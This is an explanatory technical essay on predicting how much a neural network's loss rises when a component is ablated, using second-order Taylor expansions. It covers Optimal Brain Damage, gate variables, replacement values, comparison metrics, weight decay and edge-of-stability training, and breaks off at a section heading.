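# Predicting the effect of an ablation from the loss gradient and Hessian, and where the prediction fails

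## What an ablation does and how a second-order expansion predicts it

An ablation removes a component from a trained neural network by setting its weights or output to zero or some other fixed value, then runs the network without retraining it. Researchers use ablations to find out what a component does: if the network performs much worse without it, the component mattered for the task. Engineers use them for pruning, which means deleting the parts of a network that matter least to make it smaller and reduce the compute it needs. Both need to know how much the network's error rises when each component is removed. Measuring this directly takes a separate run of the network for each component. A second-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its slope and curvature there, can estimate the rise without removing anything. The estimate can be very good, but it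 can also be wrong by a factor of three on an example simple enough to work out by hand.

### Weights, loss and components

A neural network passes an input, such as an image or a sentence, through a series of layers to produce an output. The output depends on the network's weights, which are numbers adjusted during training and fixed afterwards. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021), a survey of pruning, gives the number of weights in the language model GPT-3 as 175 billion, so a separate trial run for each weight is infeasible.

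A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, also contain attention heads. For each position in a text, a head scores the words for relevance, averages information from them in proportion to the scores, and multiplies the average by a matrix of output weights. A layer runs several heads in parallel and adds up their outputs, so removing a head drops one term from the sum.

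The loss measures how bad the network's outputs are, averaged over a set of examples. For a network that chooses among labels, the usual loss on one example is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. This loss is zero when that probability is 1, about 0.69 when it is 0.5, and grows without limit as it approaches 0. The measured loss change of an ablation is the loss with the component removed minus the loss of the intact network.

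Removing a component does not always reduce performance. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) multiplied each attention head's output by a mask variable and changed that variable from 1 to 0 for one head at a time. In the encoder of an English-to-French translation model, only 8 of the 96 removals changed the translation score by a statistically significant amount, and 4 of those 8 raised it.

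Measuring a component by removing it is older than transformers. Mozer and Smolensky's *Skeletonization* defined the relevance of a unit as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. Measuring this for all n units over p training patterns takes on the order of np evaluations, so they used derivatives to approximate it with less computation.

### Slope, curvature and what they leave out

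A network's weights can be written as one long list w, and its loss as a function L(w). The gradient g lists the slope of the loss in each weight, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases slightly and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, which training already uses, computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network. The Hessian H is the table of second derivatives, and its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope in weight i changes as weight j changes. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto explain that vᵀHv divided by the squared length of v is the function's curvature along the direction v, positive if it curves up and negative if it curves down.

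Now let the weights move by a step d, a list with one entry per weight. The loss changes by

L(w + d) − L(w) = gᵀd + ½ dᵀHd + R(d).

The gradient term gᵀd multiplies the slope in each weight by the distance that weight moves and adds up the products. The curvature term ½ dᵀHd corrects for the change in slope along the step, assuming the curvature stays constant. The quadratic prediction is the sum of these two terms. The remainder R(d) is the effect of the curvature changing along the step.

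If the Hessian at any point on the path differs from its starting value by at most C times the distance travelled, then the remainder R(d) is at most C‖d‖³/6 in size, where ‖d‖ is the length of the step. Doubling the step therefore multiplies this bound by eight, while the curvature term grows only fourfold. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested the bound in language models. They used activation patching, which replaces a component's output on one input with its output on another, so d is the difference between the two outputs. They estimated C by probing the Hessian at three points on each path. The bound held for 82% of the pairs of component and prompt in GPT-2, with a median slack of 3.4 times, and for 95% in Gemma-2-2B, with a median slack of 7.6 times. A bound this loose can indicate that the estimate may be wrong, but it can't be used to correct it. It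 also requires probing the Hessian away from the starting point, whereas the quadratic prediction saves computation by using the Hessian only at the starting point.

Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020) warn in *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* that such models of the loss are accurate only close to the current weights and very likely wrong for large steps. During training, an optimiser can take a shorter step when its local model is unreliable. But deleting a weight means setting it to zero, so the step in that weight is always minus its value. Deleting a neuron by its weights sets all of them to zero together. Laurent and colleagues keep steps short by pruning in many rounds and penalising the removal of large weights, and both measures preserved the loss better in their experiments. These measures affect how many weights are removed at a time and which ones, but each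 removed weight still goes all the way to zero.

Adding a curvature term can make the estimate less accurate. Zhang and Wang compared first-order and second-order estimates on a task in which the model must complete a sentence with the right name, and measured each estimate's average error on the five components with the largest true effects. The curvature term cut the error from 18% to 12% in GPT-2. In Pythia-410M, where the steps were much too long for the expansion, it overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%.

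### Optimal Brain Damage

*Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1990) turned the expansion into a pruning rule that later work still builds on. At the time, pruners commonly deleted the smallest weights first. The paper instead ranked weights by saliency, the predicted increase in loss from deleting a weight. Its network, which recognised handwritten digits, had 2,578 free parameters, so the full Hessian had about 6.5 million entries. Le Cun and colleagues made three assumptions to reduce the expansion to one number per weight, and common practice adds a fourth.

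1. Training has converged, so the weights sit at a local minimum of the loss. The gradient is then zero and the gradient term vanishes.
2. The Hessian is diagonal for practical purposes. The cross terms, which describe how the deletion of one weight alters the cost of deleting another, drop out, and the cost of several deletions is the sum of the single costs.
3. The loss is nearly quadratic, so the remainder is negligible.
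4. The Gauss-Newton matrix, the part of the Hessian that comes from the curvature of the loss in the network's outputs, can stand in for the Hessian itself.

What survives of the expansion is a sum of terms ½ hₖₖ dₖ², where hₖₖ is the second derivative in weight k. Deletion sets dₖ = −wₖ, and the saliency of weight k is therefore

sₖ = ½ hₖₖ wₖ².

A weight of 0.1 with curvature 50 has a saliency of 0.25, while a weight of 1 with curvature 0.1 has a saliency of 0.05. A rule that deletes small weights first would wrongly delete the first weight, which has the higher saliency.

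The diagonal assumption introduces no error when a single weight is ablated, because a step with one nonzero entry never touches the off-diagonal entries of H. It begins to matter when several weights are ablated together, as they are in any neuron or head. The assumption that training has converged is more doubtful. Laurent and colleagues point out that early stopping, which ends training before the loss stops falling, gives no reason to expect a zero gradient. Van der Ouderaa, Nagel and colleagues (2023) use the same expansion in *The LLM Surgeon* to prune language models with billions of weights, and they concede that the first-order term may not vanish in practice.

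If training has converged to a local minimum, no hₖₖ is negative, so no saliency is negative, and every deletion should raise the loss or leave it unchanged. But *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) reports neurons whose removal lowers the loss. It attributes this to noisy training on small batches of data and to saddle points, where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others.

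The fourth item came from the way the second derivatives were computed. Le Cun and colleagues obtained the diagonal second derivatives by passing them backward from layer to layer, which takes about as much computation as a gradient. One term in that recursion contains the second derivative of the neuron's nonlinear function and can be negative. Le Cun and colleagues note that one can sometimes neglect this term, which guarantees positive estimates. Laurent and colleagues observe that practitioners compute the Gauss-Newton matrix instead of the Hessian that appears in the 1990 equations.

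Le Cun and colleagues tested the prediction on the digit network by deleting weights in order of saliency and comparing the loss with the sum of the deleted weights' saliencies. The two agreed well up to about 800 deletions, roughly 30% of the parameters. After that, the actual loss rose above the prediction. They attribute this to the neglected cross terms and, once larger weights were being deleted, to the neglected higher-order terms.

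*Second order derivatives for network pruning* (Hassibi and Stork, 1993) proposed Optimal Brain Surgeon, which keeps the full Hessian and adjusts the surviving weights to compensate for the deletion. Minimising ½ dᵀHd subject to dₖ = −wₖ gives a saliency of wₖ² / (2[H⁻¹]ₖₖ), where [H⁻¹]ₖₖ is the k-th diagonal entry of the inverse Hessian, along with the best adjustment of every other weight. For two weights that both equal 1, with curvature 1 each and a cross term of 0.9, Optimal Brain Damage predicts that deleting the first raises the loss by 0.5. Optimal Brain Surgeon raises the second weight to 1.9 and predicts an increase of 0.095. Hassibi and Stork found strongly non-diagonal Hessians in every problem they studied. In a nine-weight network for the exclusive-or function, their method picked a weight that could be deleted without error, while Optimal Brain Damage picked one whose deletion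 could not be repaired by retraining. Optimal Brain Surgeon is a clear advance for pruning, but 0.095 is the wrong prediction for an ablation, because an ablation leaves the other weights unchanged.

### The gate

A neuron or head has many weights, but its removal needs only one variable. Mozer and Smolensky attached to each unit a coefficient that multiplies the unit's output: at 1 the unit works normally, at 0 it has no influence on the rest of the network. This coefficient is the gate, α. With every weight held fixed, the loss becomes a curve L(α), and the measured loss change is L(0) − L(1), the difference between the curve's two ends. The step from 1 to 0 is −1, so the quadratic prediction reads

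L(0) − L(1) ≈ −L′(1) + ½ L″(1),

where L′(1) and L″(1) are the slope and curvature of the curve at the intact network.

The gate's slope is something that training already computes. Suppose the component's output passes through a set of weights wₛ, such as the output matrix of an attention head or the outgoing connections of a neuron. To multiply the output by α is to replace every wₛ by αwₛ. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss in α is the sum, over these weights, of the derivative in the scaled weight times wₛ. At α = 1 the scaled weight is the weight itself, and so

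L′(1) = Σₛ gₛwₛ,

the sum of gradient times weight over the component. A second differentiation gives L″(1) = Σₛ Σₜ wₛHₛₜwₜ. Both match the earlier expansion with d = −w for the component's weights and zero elsewhere, and the double sum includes all the cross terms within the component that a sum of Optimal Brain Damage saliencies leaves out.

Molchanov and colleagues apply the first identity to the filters of image networks, using the weights that feed into each filter. The gate's position matters here. Scaling a neuron's incoming weights and its bias (the constant that many neurons add to their sum) scales the sum by the same factor, but it scales the neuron's output by that factor only if the nonlinear function passes the factor through, as the ReLU does.

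The slope also equals the dot product of the component's output and the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. Michel and colleagues ranked attention heads by this product, and *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) defines its head importance score the same way. Both take the absolute value on each example before averaging, so that helpful and harmful effects don't cancel. This gives a steadier ranking, but the result no longer estimates the change in the average loss, where those effects do cancel.

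With the gate, removing any component, whether a tiny neuron or a dominant head, is a step of length one. The difficulty of predicting the effect of a large removal now lies in the shape of L(α). Mozer and Smolensky used only the slope, which amounts to assuming that L(α) is a straight line from α = 1 to α = 0.

### A worked example

Consider a network that chooses between two labels. It forms a raw score, or logit, for each and converts the difference between them into a probability. One component adds 4 to the logit of the correct label, and nothing else contributes. With the gate at α the difference is 4α, the correct label gets the probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−4α)), and the loss is

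L(α) = ln(1 + exp(−4α)).

The intact network gives the correct label a probability of 0.982, so its loss is 0.018. Without the component, the probability falls to 0.5 and the loss rises to ln 2, or 0.693. The derivatives of the loss are L′ = −4(1 − p) and L″ = 16p(1 − p), which equal −0.072 and 0.283 at α = 1.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| First-order prediction, −L′(1) | 0.072 |
| Curvature term alone, ½ L″(1) | 0.141 |
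| Quadratic prediction, both terms | 0.213 |
| Measured loss change, L(0) − L(1) | 0.675 |

The quadratic prediction gives less than a third of the true change in loss. A saliency without the gradient term gives about a fifth, and the gradient term alone gives about a tenth.

The derivatives are correct. If the gate moves only from 1 to 0.9, the loss rises by 0.0088 and the quadratic prediction is 0.0086, an error of about 2%. The prediction fails for the full ablation because the intact network is on the flat part of the loss curve. Slope and curvature both contain the factor 1 − p, the probability of the wrong label, which is close to zero for a confident network, so weakening the component slightly barely changes the loss. But 84% of the rise happens between α = 0.5 and α = 0, and by the end the slope is 28 times steeper than at the start and the curvature 14 times greater. These increases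 can't be seen from the two derivatives at α = 1. If the component had added more than 4, both terms of the prediction would have been even smaller, while the measured change would have been closer to 0.693.

The remainder here is 0.462, larger than the prediction of 0.213. Adding the third-order term, 0.182, would raise the estimate only to 0.395, still well below the measured change of 0.675. The third derivative reaches about 6.2 along the path, so the remainder could be as large as 1.03. That bound exceeds the whole measured change, which at least shows that the second-order prediction is unreliable here.

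Mozer and Smolensky found this effect in a small experiment, where it distorted the ranking of the units as well as the size of the estimates. They trained a network with two hidden units on a rule with one exception. One unit handled the rule, which covered fifteen of the sixteen cases, and the other handled the exception. Relevance computed from the slope of the squared error at the gate was 0.029 for the rule unit and 0.033 for the exception unit, which ranked the less important unit higher. The network had learned the fifteen ordinary cases almost perfectly, so they contributed almost no gradient, and the exception, which it had learned last, dominated the sum. When Mozer and Smolensky instead computed relevance from the absolute error, whose slope does not shrink as the output nears its target, the rule unit scored 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17.

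### What the prediction leaves open

Checking a predicted loss change, such as 0.213 for some component, requires a measured one, which depends on choices such as what replaces the missing output and which examples enter the average. The terms of the expansion raise further questions. When is the gradient close enough to zero to leave out? What happens when the Hessian has negative curvature, which the Gauss-Newton matrix cannot represent? Does a Fisher matrix, which practitioners build from squared gradients because it takes even less compute, measure the same curvature?

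Predictions that work for single weights may not carry over to whole filters and neurons, or to the attention heads and neurons of language models. When many components are removed at once, their effects interact. In some directions the second derivative is zero or close to zero, and the loss change can then depend mainly on higher-order terms that the quadratic prediction omits.

If the expansion fails, we can still estimate the change by taking derivatives at several points on the path from α = 1 to α = 0, or by switching components off at random and fitting their effects to the resulting losses. Both methods take more computation than one expansion at the intact weights, so it is useful to know for which components and purposes the expansion is good enough.

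## Measuring the loss change that the prediction must match

In the two-label example, the formula for the loss gave a true rise of 0.675, so the prediction of 0.213 was too low. Real networks have no such formula, so we have to measure the true change by running the network with and without the component. The prediction and the measurement must be of the same quantity, on the same examples, with the same replacement for the component's output. Otherwise they may disagree for reasons unrelated to the Taylor expansion.

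The code also has to remove only the intended head's contribution. Each attention head in a layer writes to its own slice of a vector, and the layer's output matrix then mixes the slices. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) audited existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice after the mixing, which removes part of every head's contribution. In GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, the effects measured this way on a copying task had a correlation of 0.057 with the effects of zeroing each head before the mixing. The two methods' lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

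A small change to the gate can expose this kind of bug. Setting α to 0.99 should change the loss by about −0.01 × L′(1), where L′(1) comes from the gradient. If the measured change differs from this by more than rounding error, the measurement and the derivative are for different interventions.

### What replaces the output

Let a be the component's output on one example and c the value that replaces it. The step is d = c − a, and the quadratic prediction uses the gradient and Hessian of the loss with respect to the component's output. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) uses this form to score replacements. The derivatives don't depend on c, but the step does, so each replacement needs its own prediction.

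Suppose a neuron outputs 5 on half the examples and 3 on the other half. The slope of the loss with respect to its output is zero on every example, and the curvature is 0.3 where the output is 5 and 0.1 where it is 3.

| Replacement | New output | Step from 5 | Step from 3 | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −5 | −3 | 2.1 |
| Mean | 4 | −1 | +1 | 0.1 |
| Value from a random other input | 5 or 3 | 0 or −2 | 0 or +2 | 0.2 |
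| Constant with the lowest loss | 4.5 | −0.5 | +1.5 | 0.075 |

The highest prediction is 28 times the lowest, for the same neuron with the same derivatives. Zero ablation raises the loss so much here because it removes the neuron's average output as well as its variation around that average. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes the same distinction for attention heads. Later layers have adapted to the average during training, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for them.

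The choice between zero and mean ablation matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the performance drops from the two methods across several language models. In five of them, including Llama and Mistral, average activations were close to zero and the correlation between the two drops was between 0.988 and 0.999. In GPT-2, whose average activations often differ from zero, the correlation was 0.541. Results on GPT-2, which much of the interpretability literature uses, are therefore the most likely to change with the replacement value.

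Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue for the last row of the table, the constant that gives the ablated network the lowest loss. They reason that an ablation should measure the damage from deleting information about the input, but a replacement value can also do damage by inserting false information, which they call spoofing. Suppose a classifier relies entirely on one component to tell two inputs apart. Without that component, it should give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. If it instead receives the component's value from the other input, it becomes certain of the wrong label and its loss is infinite.

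Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the loss change under the best constant was 11% of the change under zero ablation, 33% of the change under mean ablation and 18% of the change when the component's value came from a random input. The best constant gives the smallest change by definition, but the size of the gap suggests that most of what the other methods measure is spoofing.

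The best constant is an awkward reference for a prediction meant to save compute. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, searches for it by starting from the mean and running up to 1,000 steps of gradient descent on the ablated network's loss. By the time this search has found c, and with it the step d, it has also found the loss change that the prediction was meant to avoid computing. Asiaee gives a formula that needs no search. For a single neuron, the constant is the sum of curvature times output, minus the sum of the slopes, all divided by the sum of the curvatures, which gives 4.5 in the example above. But this constant is the best one for the quadratic approximation and may not be the best for the network.

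The replacement value can also come from a matched input, such as the same sentence with different names. Each example then has its own step, and the measurement is an activation patch. Li and Janson ranked components by this method and found a rank correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from the best constant, 0.825 with the mean and 0.590 with zero. Matched inputs avoid much of the spoofing, but someone has to construct them for each task, and many behaviours have no obvious match.

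Mean replacement also suits pruning, because the constant can move into the next layer's bias. Suppose the next layer computes Wa + b and neuron j always outputs c. The neuron then contributes c times column j of W on every input. Asiaee proves that adding this amount to b and deleting the neuron leaves the next layer's result unchanged. If the neuron feeds two units with weights 0.5 and −1, and its mean is 4, the two biases change by +2 and −4. The pruned network is as small as one with the neuron set to zero. This works for any constant, but not for a value that varies with the input. It also doesn't work for the separate means that Li and Janson use at each position in the text, because all positions share one bias.

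For any of the constants, the gate still runs from 1 to 0 if the component's output becomes αa + (1 − α)c.

### Which quantity to compare

The loss on the true labels is the usual choice. Another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the intact network, which averages the logarithm of the ratio of the intact network's probabilities to the ablated network's, weighted by the intact ones. Interpretability researchers also use the logit difference, the score of the correct answer minus the score of a chosen wrong one. In the two-label example, the accuracy of the quadratic prediction varies greatly across these three measures.

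| Quantity | Predicted change | Measured change | Measured ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −4 | −4 | 1.0 |
| Loss on the true label | 0.213 | 0.675 | 3.2 |
| KL divergence from the intact network | 0.141 | 0.603 | 4.3 |

The logit difference is 4α, which is linear in the gate α, so the expansion is exact. All the error in the other rows comes from converting logits into probabilities. An accurate prediction of a logit difference is therefore no evidence that the same method predicts the loss. The KL divergence has its minimum, zero, at the intact network, so its slope there is zero and only the curvature term remains, which the Fisher matrix describes.

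The label loss and the KL divergence also measure different things. Suppose an ablation raises the probability of the correct label from 0.5 to 0.8 on one example and lowers it from 0.8 to 0.5 on another. The average loss hasn't changed, but the average KL divergence is 0.21 because the network behaves differently on both examples. Ablating a harmful component can lower the label loss, but it can't lower the KL divergence, which is zero before the ablation. Li and Janson prefer the KL divergence partly because it needs fewer examples, since the intact network gives a probability for every possible next word and a text gives only the actual one. They concede that the two measures may lead to very different conclusions.

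Accuracy is a poor reference for the prediction because it changes only when an answer flips. Its gradient and Hessian are therefore zero almost everywhere, so an expansion would predict no change. Accuracy can also hide real effects. Huang's model got 0% of arithmetic questions and 99.5% of copying tasks right. The loss varied on both tasks, but no ablation could lower the arithmetic score, and removing a head could reduce the model's confidence on copying without changing its answers.

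The choice of quantity can also change which pruning method looks better. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods for pruning Llama-3.1-8B by 25%. The paper's own method gave a worse perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) than the other method, 20.55 against 10.75, but higher accuracy on multiple-choice tests, 63.1% against 57.2%.

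### Noise in the measurement

An ablation effect is an average over a finite set of examples, and a few of them can dominate it. In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed that removing a head occasionally makes the loss spike on a few examples. They split their examples into three or five subsets, computed the loss without the head on each subset, and subtracted the intact model's average loss from the median of these losses. They report that using the mean instead made the rankings of heads less stable, but they give no figures.

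A Taylor expansion of the average loss should be compared with the mean loss change, even though the median makes a ranking more stable. Suppose the intact loss is 2.00 and the ablated losses on five subsets are 2.10, 2.11, 2.12, 2.13 and 3.14. The mean change is 0.32 and the median change is 0.12, so a perfect prediction of the average loss change would look almost three times too large next to the median. The median also hides the large increase on the last subset, which is a real effect of the ablation. It is better to report the median beside the mean and look at the examples responsible for the difference.

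Running the original and ablated networks on the same examples removes much of the noise, because a hard example is hard for both. The gradient and Hessian should be computed on those examples too. A bootstrap can then estimate the remaining noise by redrawing the examples with replacement many times and recording how much the average loss change varies. Huang selected the five strongest heads on 100 examples and measured them on another 100. Removing one of them raised the loss by 0.412 on average, with a 95% interval from 0.353 to 0.474. This interval rules out a prediction of 0.14 but can't distinguish 0.38 from 0.44. The ranking of all 144 heads was steadier, with a correlation of 0.974 between the two halves of the data.

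### Comparing predicted and measured values

The absolute error is the size of the difference between the measured and predicted change. It is in the same units as the loss, so one can average it over components, but the average is not very informative about components with small effects.

The ratio of measured to predicted change is 1 for a perfect prediction, above 1 when the prediction is too small, between 0 and 1 when it is too large, and negative when it has the wrong sign. Trust-region optimisers, which limit each training step to the region where their quadratic model is reliable, compute the same ratio. *Studying K-FAC Heuristics by Viewing Adam through a Second-Order Lens* (Clarke and Hernández-Lobato, 2023) describes a version in which the optimiser takes more cautious steps when the ratio falls below ¼ and less cautious steps when it exceeds ¾. A ratio of 3 is a good result for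 an optimiser, because the loss fell three times as much as predicted, but it is a bad error when predicting the effect of an ablation. The ratio also becomes meaningless when the predicted change is close to zero.

Sign agreement is the share of components for which the predicted and measured loss changes have the same sign. It is worth counting only for components whose measured change is clearly different from zero, because otherwise the measured sign may be noise.

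Rank correlation compares only the order of the predicted and measured changes, not their sizes. Kendall's version is the number of pairs of components that both lists put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Rank correlation is popular in pruning, where the order determines which components are removed, and Molchanov and colleagues judge their scores by correlation with measured changes. But rank correlation can be high even when the predictions have large errors, as these invented numbers show.

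| Component | Measured change | Prediction A | Prediction B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| Kendall correlation | | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Average absolute error | | 0.188 | 0.020 |

Prediction A is a third of the true loss change for every component, yet its rank correlation is perfect. Prediction B swaps the order of the two least important components, which lowers its rank correlation to 0.8, but its average error is about a ninth of A's. A is good enough for choosing which component to prune first, but it would badly mislead someone who wants to know how much pruning will raise the loss, or how much of the network's performance depends on component 5.

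In real networks the errors are rarely so uniform, and uneven errors damage the ranking too. Zhang and Wang found a GPT-2 head whose first-order estimate was 4.4 times too small. The head ranked 7th by measured effect but 27th by the estimate.

If there are too many components to measure them all, checking only those with the largest predictions will miss any that the prediction wrongly puts near zero. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, instead spread some of their measurements over the whole range of predicted sizes. On a single prompt, the errors of first-order estimates mostly had the same sign, so they added the median error of this sample to every unmeasured estimate. In the language model Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average absolute error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates.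 But a constant shift is a crude correction. It would lower the average error of Prediction A only from 0.188 to 0.148, while multiplying Prediction A by three would remove the error.

### Plotting the loss against the gate

Measuring the loss only at α = 0 can show that a prediction is wrong, but not where it went wrong. For a sample of components, it is worth running the network at several gate values and plotting the results over the parabola from the quadratic prediction. For the two-label example, the rises in loss from α = 1 are as follows.

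| Gate α | Measured rise | Rise on the parabola | Measured ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0088 | 0.0086 | 1.02 |
| 0.75 | 0.030 | 0.027 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.109 | 0.071 | 1.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.295 | 0.133 | 2.21 |
| 0 | 0.675 | 0.213 | 3.17 |

In a good fit, the measured points stay on the parabola all the way to α = 0. Here they start on it and then diverge, which means that the derivatives are right but the step is too long for a second-order approximation. If the loss is smooth and the points already miss the parabola at α = 0.9, the cause is usually a bug, noise, or derivatives computed on different examples. The loss may also rise well above the parabola halfway and return to it at α = 0. In that case the prediction matches the measured change only by coincidence, so the match is no reason to trust the prediction for other components.

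### Loss after removal and loss after retraining

All these measurements keep the remaining weights fixed, because interpretability researchers want to know what the component does in the network as it stands. Engineers usually retrain a pruned network before using it, so they care about the loss after retraining. The loss change with and without retraining can differ a lot. In the earlier two-weight example, deleting one weight raised the loss by 0.5, but only by 0.095 once the other weight had adjusted.

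Feng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, pruned and retrained about 37,000 models to test whether the loss right after removal predicts the accuracy after retraining. If it did, the Kendall correlation between the two would be clearly negative, since a low loss would go with a high final accuracy. In a tiny digit classifier, where they could try every combination, the correlation reached −0.76 when they removed 20% of one layer, but only −0.14 when they removed half of three layers. In three larger image networks it was 0.02, 0.01 and 0.19, so the removal loss was no use for choosing what to prune.

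This result is evidence against using the removal loss as a pruning criterion when retraining follows, but not against the Taylor expansion, because even a perfect prediction of the removal loss would have failed the same test. A pruning method that reaches high accuracy after retraining may also have predicted the removal loss badly. Feng and colleagues note that methods that prune large language models without retraining still benefit from the expansion and outperform deleting the smallest weights.

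## Whether the gradient term can be dropped

Le Cun and colleagues left the gradient out of their saliency because the gradient is zero at a minimum of the loss. Dropping it saves almost no computation, since one backward pass gives the sum of gradient times weight for every component. Persand, Anderson and Gregg (2020), in *Composition of Saliency Metrics for Pruning with a Myopic Oracle*, compared a score using only a first-order term with one using only a second-order term. They removed channels, the counterpart of neurons in image networks, one at a time and without retraining, until accuracy had fallen by 5%. In the small network LeNet-5, the first-order score removed 33% of the convolution weights and the second-order score 22%. In another small network, the first-order score removed 16% and the second-order score 39%. The second-order score also replaced the Hessian with squared gradients,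 so this experiment does not isolate the effect of dropping the gradient. But it suggests that neither term is small enough to ignore in every network.

A trained network can have a nonzero gradient because weight decay holds its weights away from the minimum of the loss, because a large learning rate makes them oscillate across it, or because training ends before they settle. Each cause affects the prediction differently.

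### Weight decay

Most training runs use weight decay, which penalises large weights. In its original form, training minimises L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ is a small constant. At a minimum of this sum, the gradient of the penalty, λw, cancels the loss gradient g, so g = −λw. Each component of g is therefore zero only if the corresponding weight is zero.

Removing a group S of weights changes each of them by −wₖ, so the gradient term is

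gᵀd = Σₛ (−λwₛ)(−wₛ) = λ‖w_S‖²,

where ‖w_S‖² is the sum of the squared weights in the group. This is exact and never negative. The penalty holds every weight a little closer to zero than the loss alone would, so moving a weight further towards zero raises the loss from the start.

For a single weight with curvature h, the curvature term is ½hw², and the gradient term is 2λ/h times as large. Suppose the weight decay coefficient λ is 0.0005 and the weight is 0.2. If the curvature is 0.1, the gradient term is 0.00002 and the curvature term is 0.002, so dropping the gradient term lowers the prediction by about 1%. If the curvature is 0.001, both terms are 0.00002, so dropping the gradient term halves the prediction. The relative error from ignoring weight decay is therefore largest for weights in flat directions, where the predicted loss change is small.

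The gradient term can also correct the sign of the prediction. The penalty adds λ to the curvature in every direction, so at a minimum of the penalised loss the curvature of the loss itself can be as low as −λ. For a group of weights along a direction with curvature −λ, the curvature term alone is −½λ‖w_S‖², which wrongly predicts that removing the group lowers the loss. Adding the gradient term changes the prediction to +½λ‖w_S‖².

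Developers of language models mostly use a different rule. The optimiser Adam divides each weight's step by pₖ, roughly the root mean square of that weight's recent gradients. Its variant AdamW applies the decay separately, without that division. In the notation of Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, each step changes the weights by −ηP⁻¹m − ηλw, where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the gradients and P is a diagonal matrix of the pₖ. The two parts cancel when mₖ/pₖ = −λwₖ. If m equals the gradient, then gₖ = −λpₖwₖ, and the gradient term for removing a group becomes

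λ Σₛ pₛwₛ².

Suppose a weight is 0.2, its typical gradient is 0.001, and λ is 0.1, as in most of Cai and colleagues' runs. The gradient term is then 0.000004. The original formula, λw², would give 0.004, a thousand times too large. Computing the gradient is safer than using either formula, since the values of p are part of the optimiser's state and developers rarely publish them with a model.

The formula λ‖w_S‖² is still useful as a check on a network trained with the original penalty. If the sum of gradient times weight over a group is far from −λ‖w_S‖², the weights are not at a minimum of the penalised loss. If a normalisation step rescales a layer's output to a fixed size, the layer cannot be at such a minimum unless its weights are all zero. Multiplying all its weights by a constant leaves the loss unchanged, so the sum of gradient times weight over the layer is exactly zero, but a minimum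 requires it to be −λ‖w‖².

### Oscillation at the edge of stability

Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the learning rate η and subtracts the result from the weights. An eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction in which a small move changes the gradient only along that same direction, and its eigenvalue is the curvature there. If the weights are a distance x from the minimum along an eigenvector with curvature h, the gradient along it is hx, and one step moves them to (1 − ηh)x. With η = 0.09 and h = 20 the factor is −0.8, so the weights overshoot the minimum at each step but end up closer to it. With η = 0.11 and the same h the factor is −1.2, and each step takes them further away. The switch from converging to diverging happens at h = 2/η.

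On a quadratic loss, gradient descent with learning rate η diverges if the curvature is above 2/η. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that neural networks train at this threshold without diverging. In one experiment they trained a small network on 5,000 images with a learning rate of 0.01, computing each gradient on all the images. The sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, rose until it reached 200, or 2/η. The weights then began to oscillate more and more widely along the direction of highest curvature, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. After that, the loss rose at times but fell over the long run, while the sharpness stayed close to 200. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300, the sharpness rose again and stopped at the new threshold of 300.

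The researchers saw the same behaviour in image networks and in a transformer trained on text. To avoid it in one image network, they would have needed a learning rate low enough to stay below the threshold, and training would have taken at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 at the rate they used.

With cross-entropy loss, the sharpness typically drops below the threshold late in training because the network has become confident. The same effect made the curvature so small in the two-label example.

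*Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) extended the result to Adam and similar optimisers. With Adam, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, rescaled by the same pₖ that rescale the steps, settles at (2 + 2β)/((1 − β)η), where β sets how slowly the average gradient m changes. At the usual β of 0.9 this is 38/η. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability*, a 2026 study with image networks, gives the same formula and attributes the increase from 2/η to the averaging of gradients. The quadratic prediction uses the ordinary Hessian, whose largest eigenvalue usually keeps rising, so comparing that eigenvalue with 2/η can't show whether a network trained with Adam is at the edge.

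### Why the oscillation stays bounded

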